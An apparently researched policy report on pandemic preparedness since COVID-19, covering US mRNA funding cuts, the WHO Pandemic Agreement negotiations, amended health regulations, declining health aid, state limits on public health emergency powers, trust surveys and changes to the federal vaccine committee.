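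A trial of mFlusiva, Moderna's mRNA vaccine against seasonal flu, directly compared the two technologies. Among 40,805 adults aged 50 and over, 2.0 per cent of those who received mFlusiva fell ill with confirmed influenza, compared with 2.8 per cent of those who received a standard-dose flu vaccine, the kind most people already get. AJMC's *FDA Advisory Committee Supports Moderna mRNA Flu Vaccine Review* (2026) gives the relative reduction as 26.6 per cent. The absolute reduction is modest, at eight fewer cases per 1,000 people.

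In February 2026 the FDA at first refused to review Moderna's application for mFlusiva, objecting that the company should have compared it with the high-dose vaccine recommended for people aged 65 and over. The objection was reasonable for that group, because beating a standard dose does not show that a vaccine beats the one they would otherwise receive. But it was a weak reason to refuse the whole application, which also covered people in their fifties. Infectious disease experts protested, and others warned that companies would stop investing if the agency acted this way. Moderna announced a compromise eight days after receiving the refusal, according to BioSpace's *FDA Reverses Course on Moderna’s mRNA Flu Shot Application, Promising August Decision*.

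The FDA's outside advisers voted unanimously in June that the benefits outweighed the risks in both age groups, and the agency approved the vaccine on 5 August 2026. The approval came exactly a year after Kennedy, whose department includes the FDA, dismissed mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 and flu. Approval for people aged 65 and over is provisional. It rests on immune responses in a separate trial of 2,992 adults, according to Consultant360, and Moderna must still confirm the benefit. Two days after the approval, CDC had still not issued recommendations for mFlusiva, Barrie (2026) reported in *Moderna mRNA flu shot wins FDA approval but awaits CDC recommendations*.

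Kennedy also argued that the money should go to "safer, broader vaccine platforms", and HHS gave whole-virus vaccines as an example. Their advantage is that a killed virus contains many proteins, so the immune system may learn to recognise parts that change little from strain to strain, whereas an mRNA vaccine usually carries instructions for only one or two. Governments could stockpile a vaccine that worked against all influenza strains, and would then have less need to develop new ones quickly. But researchers have sought such a vaccine for decades without getting one licensed. Until they do, making a whole-virus vaccine against an unfamiliar pathogen still requires growing the pathogen first. According to Fortune, the Biden administration had presented mRNA as an addition to older methods. Using both seems safer, because nobody knows which method will suit the next virus.

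### Whether companies can pay

In February 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, gave a different reason for the cuts. He told reporters that the government still believed in mRNA, but that the companies that made the vaccines had earned more than $50 billion and "can fund their own research". BioSpace's *FDA’s Makary Backs mRNA Vaccines* (2026) gives peak sales of $37.8 billion for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine and $18.4 billion for Moderna's. Makary's argument is hard to reconcile with Kennedy's, since a technology that does not work would be a poor investment for anyone. It also does not apply to Emory University, which had no such profits.

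Moderna could have afforded to continue its bird flu work, although the company is much smaller than at its peak. Its revenue in 2025 was $1.94 billion, and it reported a loss of about $0.8 billion for the second quarter of 2026 (Moderna, 2026). But it spent $651 million on research in that quarter and expected to end the year with around $5 billion in cash.

Companies have little commercial reason to develop pandemic vaccines in advance. Seasonal flu vaccines have customers every autumn, but a pandemic vaccine has almost none until a pandemic begins, and governments are the main buyers even then. Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, said in January 2026 that American policy made it hard to see a return on vaccine development, and the company scaled its investment down, according to BioSpace's *Moderna maintains 10% growth target despite Phase 3 norovirus miss* (2026). Makary himself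 said that public money should go to research "that is otherwise not getting funded", a description that fits vaccines against pandemics that may never come well.

### What remains at the research agencies

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) also moved away from pandemic preparedness. In 2025 it ended support for a group of university centres that it had set up after COVID-19 to find antiviral drugs against pandemic threats. In February 2026 *Nature* reported that staff at the NIH's infectious disease institute had received emailed instructions to remove "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from its website. According to HealthDay's summary of the report (2026), *Nature* saw the emails but did not identify the sender.

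About a third of the institute's $6.6 billion budget was still supporting research on emerging diseases and related threats, and changing the website did not itself cut that funding. The new wording matters because it matches what the institute's leaders had written a month earlier, when they promised to concentrate on the diseases "that Americans currently face", which by definition exclude a future pandemic. This is close to the reasoning behind the cycle of panic and neglect, but here officials openly adopted it as policy.

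Other biodefence work grew. In August 2026 BARDA increased a prize competition for antiviral drugs from $100 million to $150 million, according to ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026). The first-stage winners, including teams at Stanford and Rockefeller universities, are looking for drugs that work against whole families of viruses, such as the one that contains dengue and Zika. The administration has therefore kept some of the aims of the NIH antiviral programme, but the new competition has to repeat some of the start-up work the older centres had already done.

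The government still supports some mRNA work. The National Cancer Institute, which is part of NIH, planned to begin a partnership in December 2026 to speed up personalised cancer vaccines, most of which use mRNA, according to Asianet Newsable's *BNTX, NVAX, MRNA Lead Vaccine Rally*. Work on cancer keeps scientists and suppliers in practice, which would help in a pandemic. But factories for personalised vaccines make each batch for a single patient and are not equipped to make hundreds of millions of identical doses.

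### What moved abroad

CEPI, which governments and foundations fund, replaced part of the funding that BARDA had cancelled. In December 2025 it agreed to pay up to $54.3 million towards the large trial that Moderna's bird flu vaccine needs before regulators can license it (CEPI, 2025). This is less than a tenth of the cancelled award, and about as much as Moderna spent on research every eight days in the spring of 2026. In return, Moderna promised to reserve 20 per cent of the vaccine's production capacity for low- and middle-income countries if the vaccine is licensed and a flu pandemic comes.

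The trial is under way in Britain and the United States, according to Gavi's *How a rapid-response bird flu vaccine trial is shaping global preparedness*. Britain also has a Moderna factory, the first in the country to make mRNA vaccines, and a long-term supply agreement with the company. Moderna has also agreed to collaborate with a Brazilian manufacturer.

The Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo has since become another test of mRNA vaccines. By 25 October 2026, the epidemic had killed 4,887 people with confirmed infections. It is caused by the Bundibugyo virus, for which no licensed vaccine exists. CEPI committed up to $58.5 million to an mRNA candidate from Moderna. On 22 October, a little over five months after US officials learned of the outbreak, advisers to WHO recommended the candidate for a trial of whether it prevents disease (Moderna, 2026).

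BARDA backed a different candidate, with $36 million of a contract worth up to $99 million, according to IAVI (2026), the nonprofit developing it. The vaccine uses a modified livestock virus to carry an Ebola protein, much like a licensed vaccine against another species of Ebola virus. The licensed vaccine's record makes BARDA's choice defensible, but IAVI's candidate had not completed its first human trial when Moderna's was ready for the next stage. Neither candidate has yet been shown to protect people from the disease.

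In a bird flu pandemic, the US government could probably still get vaccine doses from Moderna's American factories. It would have to negotiate for them during the emergency, because in May 2025 it gave up its contractual right to buy them.

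## The WHO Pandemic Agreement and international funding

US cuts would matter less if other countries could rely on one another for samples, vaccines and money in the next pandemic. In March 2021 more than twenty presidents and prime ministers, along with WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called for a treaty to arrange this. WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. No country has signed it, because it cannot open for signature until members finish an annex that they were still negotiating in November 2026.

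### Five years of negotiation

The World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states meet, set up a negotiating body in December 2021 and asked it for a treaty by May 2024. The negotiators missed that date and got another year, during which they met six more times (WHO, 2025). On 19 May 2025 a committee of the Assembly approved the text by 124 votes to none. Eleven countries abstained, including Russia, Italy, Poland, Iran and Israel, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025). The full Assembly adopted the treaty by consensus the next day.

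The negotiators got that far by postponing the hardest part, the annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS). The annex is meant to set the terms on which countries share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, including what they get in return. The Assembly gave a new working group until May 2026 to write it. In March 2026 the group added a round of talks for late April, according to KBC's *WHO members extend pandemic pact talks*. In May the Assembly extended the deadline by a year.

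The group's ninth meeting ended on 13 November 2026. Members claimed "significant progress" and again committed to finishing by May 2027, according to *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report published by Boursorama. They planned three more rounds between January and March. Tedros told them that "the deadline is the next pandemic", according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article in Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the treaty.

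Even if the annex is finished, governments would still have to sign and ratify the treaty. Ratification is the step that binds them, and in many countries it needs a vote in parliament. The treaty takes effect 30 days after the sixtieth ratification. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand who co-chairs the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, estimated in May 2026 that this could be two to three years away. "The longer it drags on, the harder it gets," she said in The Straits Times' *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* (2026). If her estimate is right, the treaty will take effect eight or nine years after COVID-19 began, whereas governments agreed two conventions on nuclear accidents within five months of the Chernobyl disaster.

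### What the Agreement would require

The text published by WHO (2025) would require each party to plan how to prevent and detect outbreaks in animals as well as people, strengthen its medicines regulator, monitor its own preparedness and report on how it carries out the treaty. Each party would also need a policy on what to ask of companies that develop vaccines or drugs with public money, such as affordable prices or licences for manufacturers in poorer countries. WHO would coordinate a supply network to get products to the countries that need them.

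Most of these duties come with a qualification. The duty to make surveillance plans is "subject to the availability of resources", governments would strengthen funding "to the extent feasible", and technology transfer would happen "as mutually agreed". Vaccine hoarding was one of the main grievances behind the treaty, yet a party need only "consider" setting aside part of what it buys for countries in difficulty, so it could decide against sharing and still comply.

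Enforcement is even weaker. The parties would eventually create a body to review national reports, but it would have to be "non-punitive" and could make only non-binding recommendations. Two governments in a dispute could go to arbitration only if both agreed. A party could give notice of withdrawal once the treaty had been in force for it for two years, and leave a year after giving notice. The Agreement also expressly denies WHO any authority to order travel bans, vaccine mandates or lockdowns.

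Treaties without penalties can still do some good. Journalists and opposition politicians can use a public report to hold a government to account, and a health minister can cite an international duty when arguing with the finance ministry. But a legislature could probably cut its disease surveillance budget without clearly breaking the Agreement.

### Samples in exchange for vaccines

The annex would contain the obligations that are hardest to evade. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would aim to give WHO access to 20 per cent of its vaccines, drugs and tests against the pathogen as it produced them. It would donate at least half of that share and reserve the rest for WHO at affordable prices. A company making 50 million doses a month would therefore offer WHO 10 million, at least 5 million of them free. Companies would take on these obligations through legally binding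 contracts with WHO. Among other things, the annex still has to define which companies count as participating manufacturers.

The idea is older than COVID-19. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories, objecting that companies used them to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford. WHO's members responded in 2011 with a framework for pandemic influenza, under which manufacturers that receive samples promise WHO a share of their products or other help. The annex would apply a similar arrangement to other pathogens.

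Developing countries fear that they will give up their samples and then wait for vaccines, as they did in 2021. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group, told the November meeting that sharing samples and sharing benefits were "two inseparable pillars on an equal footing". The group proposes a "federated model", in which samples and data stay with the country or region that collected them. A manufacturer would get access by accepting the terms of that country or region and signing a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. In May, South Africa's delegate argued that a "hollow annex" would be worse than none because it would lock in failure.

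European countries, particularly those with large drug industries, reply that compulsory benefit-sharing could discourage the research that produces vaccines. They also want pathogens reported quickly. The development of COVID-19 vaccines supports the case for speed, since any company could start work from the published genome without first signing an agreement.

The positions below come mainly from *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries. The row on genetic sequences draws on the Hindustan Times article *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Neither bloc is united on every point.

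| Point in dispute | Many developing countries | Many developed countries |
|---|---|---|
| Which pathogens the annex covers | A definition with fixed limits | An open-ended definition |
| When a country must report one | After its own risk assessment | Within 24 hours of identifying it |
| Who can use genetic sequences | Users whom WHO can trace and hold to a contract | Anyone, anonymously |
| When companies owe benefits | From the early stages of an outbreak | Some would limit them to pandemic emergencies |

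Access to sequences is probably the hardest of these to settle. A government can withhold a virus sample until a company signs a contract, but once a sequence is in an open database, anyone can copy it. If users are anonymous, WHO cannot tell which company owes it vaccines. Some negotiators argue that companies will find sequences somewhere whatever the annex contains. Pakistan answered in November that "availability somewhere" is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access, and that countries will share faster when they can see what they will get in return.

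A compromise seems possible, because companies could sign standard contracts years before an outbreak and have nothing to negotiate in the first weeks, when delay does the most harm. This would not help with a company that refused to sign and got the sequence from somebody else, and an academic laboratory might not know in advance that it would need a contract.

In this dispute, governments that lived through the same disaster have drawn different lessons from it. European negotiators want early warning and early data, and African negotiators want a guarantee of supply. Warning and supply both failed in 2020 and 2021, so neither side is simply refusing to learn. But a treaty that corrects both failures needs agreement between countries with conflicting interests, and alarm about the next pandemic does not remove that conflict.

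### The health regulations that took effect

WHO's members had more success with a narrower reform. In June 2024 they amended the International Health Regulations, and the changes took effect in most countries in September 2025. The main change added a new level of alert. WHO could already declare a public health emergency of international concern, but it has used that declaration for events as different as Zika and COVID-19. When Tedros called COVID-19 a pandemic in March 2020, the word had no legal effect.

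The amended regulations define a "pandemic emergency" as a communicable disease that requires a rapid, coordinated international response and meets three other conditions. It must be spreading widely across several countries, exceeding the capacity of their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. WHO can therefore declare a pandemic emergency before health systems are overwhelmed. The amendments require each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the regulations, and they created a committee to help countries do so. They also created a mechanism to coordinate finance that the Pandemic Agreement would also use.

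The amendments took effect partly because WHO's constitution makes changes to its regulations binding on every member that does not reject them by a deadline, whereas a treaty binds only the countries that ratify it. A government too busy or divided to act is therefore bound by the amendments but not the treaty. The amendments also required less of governments and manufacturers, and did not reserve a fixed share of vaccine production for WHO.

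The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, citing national sovereignty, and Italy also rejected them. Canada accepted them, and they took effect there in May 2026, according to Rebel News. On the four questions about durability, the amendments exist in law, but no pandemic has yet tested whether the new alert makes governments act sooner. The coordinating mechanism is not a fund, so a country that cannot afford a laboratory still has to find a donor.

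### Adoption without the United States

Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from WHO on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and the country took no part in the final months of negotiation. The US government considers the withdrawal to have taken effect on 22 January 2026. Supporters of the Agreement can reply that adopting it under those conditions was a remarkable achievement. Think Global Health (2025) called the Agreement the first legally binding instrument on governing pandemics, and Tedros said that "the world is safer today", according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025).

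More than a hundred governments voted for a common text, and none voted against it, four months after the United States, WHO's largest donor, announced that it was leaving. If the treaty had depended on American leadership, the talks would have collapsed in early 2025. Governments have kept negotiating since then, which is evidence that COVID-19 left some lasting political will.

The description of the Agreement as "unprecedented" needs qualifying. WHO's 2003 tobacco convention has more than 180 parties even though the United States never ratified it, so a health treaty can work without the United States. The International Health Regulations were already binding and covered pandemics. The Agreement itself is not yet binding, because 60 parties must ratify it first.

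American absence would also harm this agreement more than it harmed the tobacco convention. A country can tax cigarettes whatever the United States does, but a vaccine-sharing scheme depends on manufacturers, and several of the largest are American. Those companies could still sign contracts with WHO, and might want to if that were the easiest way to get samples. But the American government could restrict exports to keep the first doses at home, without breaking any treaty obligation.

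### Money after the emergency

Money for preparedness was short even before the American withdrawal. WHO and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that poorer countries needed about $10.5 billion more a year in international funding to prepare for pandemics. That year the World Bank began hosting the Pandemic Fund, which gives grants for laboratories, disease surveillance and health workers. Donors provided about $2 billion at the start. In 2024 the fund asked for another $2 billion, and donors had pledged about half of it by the end of October.

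In its first two rounds, in 2023 and 2024, the fund awarded $885 million, roughly what the estimate implied countries needed every month. The comparison is a little unfair because the fund was never meant to close the gap alone and its grants attract other money. Still, the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness had argued in 2017 that preparedness was cheap, and after a pandemic that had cost them trillions, donors did not raise even these sums easily.

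The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimated that total health aid rose to about $80 billion in 2021, then fell to about $50 billion by 2024 and about $39 billion in 2025, back to its 2009 level. Much of the drop by 2024 was money for COVID-19 vaccines and treatment, which donors had no reason to keep paying. In 2025, however, governments were cutting programmes that predated the pandemic.

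Most of that fall came from the United States. The Trump administration ended most of the programmes of the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and closed the agency in July 2025, moving what was left to the State Department. European donors did not fill the gap. Britain announced that it would cut aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027 to pay for defence, and Germany and France also made cuts. As Downs's account of fading attention would predict, these governments had found more urgent uses for the money without deciding that pandemics were harmless.

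The cuts also affect the ability to notice outbreaks. Countries carried out and submitted only 18 national immunisation surveys for 2025, down from 50 the year before, according to Oman Observer's *UN warns of cracks in global immunisation system* (2026). The UN report also found record vaccine coverage in a group of 57 low-income countries, so the damage is not yet general. But an official cautioned that the 2025 data did not fully show the effect of the cuts, and fewer surveys will make it harder to see.

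The evidence from WHO's finances is more mixed, because its members committed more money but not enough to make up for what WHO was losing. In May 2025 they approved a 20 per cent rise in their compulsory dues, according to WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025). Dues are more useful to WHO than voluntary gifts of the same size, because donors usually attach conditions to gifts. China also promised up to $500 million more over five years, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2025). But the same Assembly approved a base budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than WHO had originally proposed.

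### The Monitoring Board's verdict

In May 2026 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which had warned in 2019 of a pandemic, concluded that the world was "not safer" from pandemics. The board's *A World on the Edge* (2026) compares the six international health emergencies that WHO newly declared over the decade. They were the West African and Congolese Ebola epidemics, Zika, COVID-19 and two emergencies over mpox, a viral disease spread mainly by close physical contact.

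GPMB's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) describes the board's framework of 90 indicators, which are grouped into risk, preparedness and impact. Its researchers combined global databases, national reports and published studies, then classed each trend as improving, worsening or unclear. Because the report concentrates on impact, it mostly measures how much harm emergencies did and how well societies recovered, and only indirectly how well countries would cope with a new virus.

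Mpox vaccines took 24 to 27 months to reach affected low-income countries, compared with 17 months for COVID-19 vaccines, according to The Week's *Is the world becoming more vulnerable to future pandemics?* (2026). The board's press release gives the mpox delay as almost two years. Both figures understate the failure, because manufacturers already had a licensed mpox vaccine when the 2022 outbreak began, whereas nobody had a COVID-19 vaccine for most of 2020.

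The board blames limited manufacturing capacity, production concentrated in rich countries, export restrictions, advance purchases and slow financing. It also describes "equity fatigue", in which governments now see fair distribution as too complex or too politically damaging. Donors and regulators may also have felt less urgency because mpox killed far fewer people than COVID-19. A deadlier outbreak might get a faster response, but it would also give rich countries more reason to keep their doses. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, has since joined a global initiative to improve access to mpox vaccines.

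Other parts of the case are weaker. WHO detected almost twice as many health emergencies in 2024 as in 2015, but some of the increase may come from better detection, which improves safety. The board found that national output fell by 5.1 per cent during the West African Ebola epidemic and 2.9 per cent during COVID-19, and that economic results were worse where governments relied more on restrictions. Six emergencies are too few to establish a trend, and their costs depended heavily on which virus caused them. Measures of democracy and trust were still below their pre-pandemic levels in 2024, but other events in those years may have contributed.

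The board also acknowledges that knowledge and tools have improved since 2019. Sunil Kumar, a doctor, cited better intensive care, oxygen supplies and rapid tests in an interview with The Week. "Not safer" is a judgement that growing risks have cancelled out these gains. The evidence for that judgement is strong on aid and access to vaccines, but much less certain on the overall chance of a disaster.

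Other bodies reached similar conclusions. The United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), a July draft of the declaration that the General Assembly adopted that autumn, described the world as "still insufficiently prepared". The Independent Panel's *A World Safer* (2026) argued that existing monitoring cannot fully answer basic questions about pandemic risk, so governments are to some degree "flying blind".

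The GPMB asked governments to create a permanent, independent body to track that risk. The GPMB's own mandate ends in 2026, and the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks progress towards having vaccines, drugs and tests within 100 days, is also due to close, according to IPPS (2026).

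## The political reaction against public health powers

Stalled treaty talks or a lapsed budget leave a country about as prepared as it was before a disaster, but a political reaction can leave it less prepared. Since 2021 many American state legislatures have limited what governors and health officials may order during an outbreak, and in 2025 the federal government dismissed the committee that advised it on vaccines. The politicians behind these changes remembered COVID-19, but many of them blamed the response for much of the damage.

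### What the state laws changed

American states hold most of the legal power to quarantine people, close businesses and require vaccines for school. Before the pandemic, legislatures had let governors and health officers exercise much of this power by order. Between January 2021 and 20 May 2022, legislators introduced 1,531 bills on emergency health authority, according to the Center for Public Health Law Research's *Trends in US State Public Health Emergency Laws, 2021–2022* (2023). Of these, 191 became law, in 43 states and the District of Columbia. Some of these laws expanded officials' powers, so the total overstates the reaction.

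The number of states that limited public health powers depends on the definition. The Center's *Nearly half of all states have now passed laws limiting authority* (2022) reported that 21 states had newly limited the state executive's emergency orders. Kaiser Health News' *Most states have cut back public health powers amid pandemic* used a broader definition and found at least 26 states with laws that permanently weakened the government's authority to protect public health. In three more states, an executive order, ballot initiative or court ruling cut back long-held powers. Neither count includes laws passed since the middle of 2022.

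These laws typically restrict who may issue an emergency order, what it may cover and how long it lasts, or let legislators end it. The Center for Public Health Law Research (2022) found that Utah was the only state to apply all four limits to both state and local health officials. The Nation's Health, a public health newspaper, reports that North Dakota requires elected officials to approve a health officer's emergency actions, Kansas lets a county replace the governor's order with a weaker one, and Tennessee stopped its governor and health officials from requiring COVID-19 vaccination.

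### The case for curbing emergency powers

The reformers had real grievances. Legislators wrote most emergency laws with hurricanes or riots in mind. In those emergencies, a governor has to act within hours and the danger passes within weeks. California's COVID-19 emergency lasted from March 2020 to February 2023, and its legislature met many times during that period. An order that was reasonable in the first month, when nobody knew how lethal the virus was, needed a better justification by the twelfth month.

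Reformers also argue that health officials discounted harms outside their own field. Health officers are held responsible for outbreaks, but not for lost schooling or failed businesses. School closures are the best example. Children were at much lower risk than adults, yet many American districts kept classrooms closed long after schools in much of Europe had reopened. In 2022, national mathematics scores fell more than at any time since the tests began in 1990, although closures were not the only cause.

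Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, considers some of this criticism revisionist. In CIDRAP's *The pandemic debate the US isn't having*, he replies that officials closed schools in reaction to more than 1,500 child deaths, most of them in 2021 and 2022. But governors first closed schools in March 2020, so later deaths cannot explain that decision. A better defence is that officials then had little data on children and knew that schools spread influenza. States rewrote officials' emergency authority without the bipartisan review Osterholm wants, which would be modelled on the 9/11 Commission and examine how officials should use that authority.

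The argument that legislatures should decide does not depend on whether the closures worked. Closing a school or a restaurant helps some people at the expense of others, and voters can remove a legislator who gets the balance wrong but usually not an appointed health officer. People may also comply more readily with a rule their representatives approved. But many legislatures meet for only part of the year. Idaho's 2025 session ended on 4 April, after 89 days, so an outbreak in May would have required a special session or an official who could act first and seek approval later.

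### Idaho's medical freedom law

Idaho already had a Coronavirus Stop Act, which restricted requirements for COVID-19 vaccination. The Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1210* (2025) renamed it the Idaho Medical Freedom Act and replaced "coronavirus vaccination" with "medical intervention" in its main bans. The new term covers any procedure, treatment, device, drug or action "taken to diagnose, prevent, or cure a disease", which is broad enough to include tests and masks as well as vaccines.

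Under the Act, a business may not refuse to serve people because they have not used a medical intervention, and most employers may not make one a condition of work. State and local governments may not require one unless federal law does. Employers that receive Medicare or Medicaid money, including most hospitals, may still set requirements for their staff. Businesses may also require protective equipment under established industry standards, but that exception does not cover vaccine and mask rules introduced during COVID-19.

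The Act also bars schools from requiring medical interventions, but this ban is subject to older laws, including Idaho's school immunisation statute, which already lets parents opt out. The Idaho Republican Party says the Act guarantees that no school can require any intervention, which ignores those older laws.

The clause most likely to matter in an outbreak, near the end, provides that "under no circumstance" may anyone exclude a healthy person because of vaccination status. When measles appears in a school, health officials normally send exposed, unvaccinated children home for about three weeks, because people with measles become infectious several days before the rash appears. A child who seems healthy may already be spreading the disease, so waiting to exclude the child until symptoms are visible is too late to protect classmates.

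Governor Brad Little vetoed an earlier version, and lawmakers sent him the rewrite on the last day of the session (Pfannenstiel, 2025). The House amended it just before 2 p.m., and Little signed it at 4:42 p.m. (Idaho EdNews, *Statehouse roundup, 4.4.25*, 2025). Lawmakers had very little time to examine a change that reached far beyond COVID-19, but this speed also means that a legislature in session could lift the ban quickly if it wanted to.

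Healthbeat's *Idaho's Medical Freedom Act disarms public health* (2025) contrasts the law with *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*, the 1905 case in which the Supreme Court upheld compulsory smallpox vaccination. *Jacobson* permits states to require vaccination but does not oblige them to, so Idaho was free to give up the power. As a ban, the Act stays in force until somebody repeals it, whereas the White House pandemic office needed a director, staff and money every year.

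### Florida's school vaccine rules

In September 2025 Florida's surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, promised to end all the state's vaccine mandates, "every last one of them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Takes Steps to End All Vaccine Mandates in the State* (2025). He could not do this alone, because state law requires schoolchildren to have vaccines against seven diseases, including measles and polio. His department added four more vaccines by rule, against hepatitis B, chickenpox, pneumococcal disease and Hib, a bacterium that can cause meningitis.

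No Florida legislator filed a bill to repeal the statutory school vaccine requirements in 2026, and proposals to widen exemptions passed the Senate but failed in the House, according to CBS News' *Florida drops bid to widen school vaccine exemptions*. In August the state health department proposed to repeal the four requirements it controlled. It also proposed letting parents opt out on moral or ethical grounds, but had dropped that part by the end of September.

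Ladapo said he sought the repeal to protect parental rights, and acknowledged that safety and effectiveness were not his reasons. In October a school nurse, a leukaemia patient, a doctor and the state's academy of family physicians challenged the proposal (WLRN, *Proposed school, daycare vaccine changes challenged in administrative court*, 2026). They argue that the law requires the department to ensure that all children are immunised, and that the legislature has already set the limits of parental choice by allowing religious and medical exemptions. The challenge halted the repeal, and a four-day hearing was due to begin on 14 December 2026 (Sexton, *Number of plaintiffs in vaccine rule challenge grows by two*, 2026).

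Ladapo's approach conflicted with the reformers' principle that legislatures should decide, since he was using an agency's power to pursue a policy that legislators had declined to adopt. He did not clearly have public support either. In a national poll by KFF and The Washington Post, 81 per cent of parents supported school vaccine requirements, according to KFF Health News' *Efforts To End School Vaccine Mandates Hit a Wall in Florida*.

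Some states have kept stricter rules. Maine ended religious exemptions from school vaccine requirements in 2019, and 71 per cent of voters backed the change the following year. According to NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026), the US Supreme Court refused a father's emergency request for an exemption on 3 December 2026, leaving Maine's law in force while the lawsuit continues. Maine noted that the father had applied one day after the United States lost its measles-elimination status, which a country keeps only if no chain of infection lasts a year.

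### Oversight and lost tools

One way to judge these laws is to imagine a much deadlier virus and ask who could still order protective measures.

| Kind of limit | Example | Who could act against a deadlier virus |
|---|---|---|
| Orders expire, or legislators can end them | Utah | Officials at first, then legislators |
| Elected officials must approve a health officer's action | North Dakota | Health officers, once they have approval |
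| Counties can weaken a governor's order | Kansas | The governor, except where counties disagree |
| Ban on requiring one vaccine | Tennessee | Officials, if the disease is not COVID-19 |
| Ban on most medical requirements | Idaho | Few bodies, unless legislators change the law |

Time limits and legislative votes restore oversight because officials keep their powers but someone else must agree to their use. North Dakota's rule also restores oversight, though it makes action somewhat slower. The Kansas rule is harder to defend because infected people cross county lines, so a county that relaxes its rules puts its neighbours at risk. Idaho's law removes the power itself, from private businesses as well as officials. Although the law is about freedom, it prevents a shop owner with a weak immune system from requiring customers to wear masks.

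The Network for Public Health Law's *State Laws Limiting Public Health Protections* (2022) argues that states passed these limits in haste and will respond less effectively to future pandemics. The network supports health officials, so it has reason to defend their powers. Its criticism is persuasive against broad bans but much less so against a clause that makes a governor return to the legislature after a month or two.

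### What the trust surveys show

Officials who have lost legal powers depend more on persuasion, but Americans have become harder to persuade. In *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues (2024) analysed 582,634 responses from 443,455 adults across 24 rounds of an online survey. The share who trusted physicians and hospitals "a lot" fell from 71.5 per cent in April 2020 to 40.1 per cent in January 2024. Trust fell in every demographic group they examined.

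Most of the other respondents had not lost all trust. In the spring and summer of 2023, 47 per cent chose "some", 8 per cent "a little" and under 3 per cent "not at all". April 2020 was also an unusual starting point. In a Gallup series that Perlis and colleagues cite, 65 per cent of Americans rated physicians' ethics highly in 2019, 77 per cent in 2020 and 56 per cent in 2023. By that measure, much of the fall reversed an early surge, though trust ended below its pre-pandemic level.

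The wording also changed. Until August 2022 the survey asked whether physicians and hospitals would "do the right thing to handle the current coronavirus (COVID-19) outbreak", and afterwards only whether they would "do what is right". The researchers put both versions to 4,001 people in 2023 and found a correlation of 0.76. People who gave high answers to one version tended to give high answers to the other, but one version could still produce lower answers overall. However, the decline appeared both before and after the change.

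The odds of being vaccinated against COVID-19 were about five times as high among people with a lot of trust in doctors and hospitals as among people with none, after adjustment for age, income and similar characteristics. The survey cannot show that lower trust caused people to refuse vaccines, or that lockdowns and mandates caused trust to fall. Everyone lived through the pandemic, so there is no unaffected group for comparison, and most people in each round had not taken part in the one before. Among 200 people with low trust who explained why, the most common theme was that doctors put money before patients, followed by poor care. The survey did not measure trust in the health officials who issued the orders.

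### The reaction outside the United States

Evidence from China suggests that a pandemic does not necessarily lower trust in medicine. Perlis and colleagues cite a large study in which Chinese people's trust in physicians rose markedly during the government's COVID-19 response. *Investigating the Relationships Between Public Health Literacy and Public Trust in Physicians* found that 74 per cent of respondents trusted physicians, compared with 64.2 per cent in earlier research. The two figures are not closely comparable, because the newer survey asked only about doctors' competence to treat COVID-19. Respondents may also have been reluctant to criticise a national campaign to a researcher.

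People could trust doctors and still oppose the restrictions. In November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against lockdowns, and the government dropped most of its controls within weeks. In Switzerland, opponents of the national COVID-19 law forced three referendums between 2021 and 2023 and lost them all. These cases show that resentment of the restrictions extended beyond the United States, but they suggest that it did not inevitably lead to permanent cuts to health powers.

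### The federal vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends which vaccines Americans should receive and when. Once CDC adopts a recommendation, most private insurers must cover the vaccine without charge. The committee also decides which vaccines the government buys for children whose families might not be able to afford them.

In June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members. He said this was necessary to restore confidence undermined by public distrust and perceived conflicts of interest, according to RISE Health's *Federal judge stops HHS, CDC vaccine policy overhaul*. The complaints about money in the trust survey give his argument some support, although they were about doctors and hospitals. But the replacements he chose included prominent critics of vaccines, and in the following months he also cut BARDA's mRNA projects.

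The new committee stopped recommending routine COVID-19 vaccination and weakened the recommendation to vaccinate babies against hepatitis B at birth. In January 2026 CDC cut its routine childhood vaccine recommendations from 17 to 11. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued, and on 16 March federal judge Brian Murphy suspended the new schedule, the committee's votes and 13 of its 15 appointments. He found that only about six of the 15 appointees had meaningful relevant experience, according to History of Vaccines.

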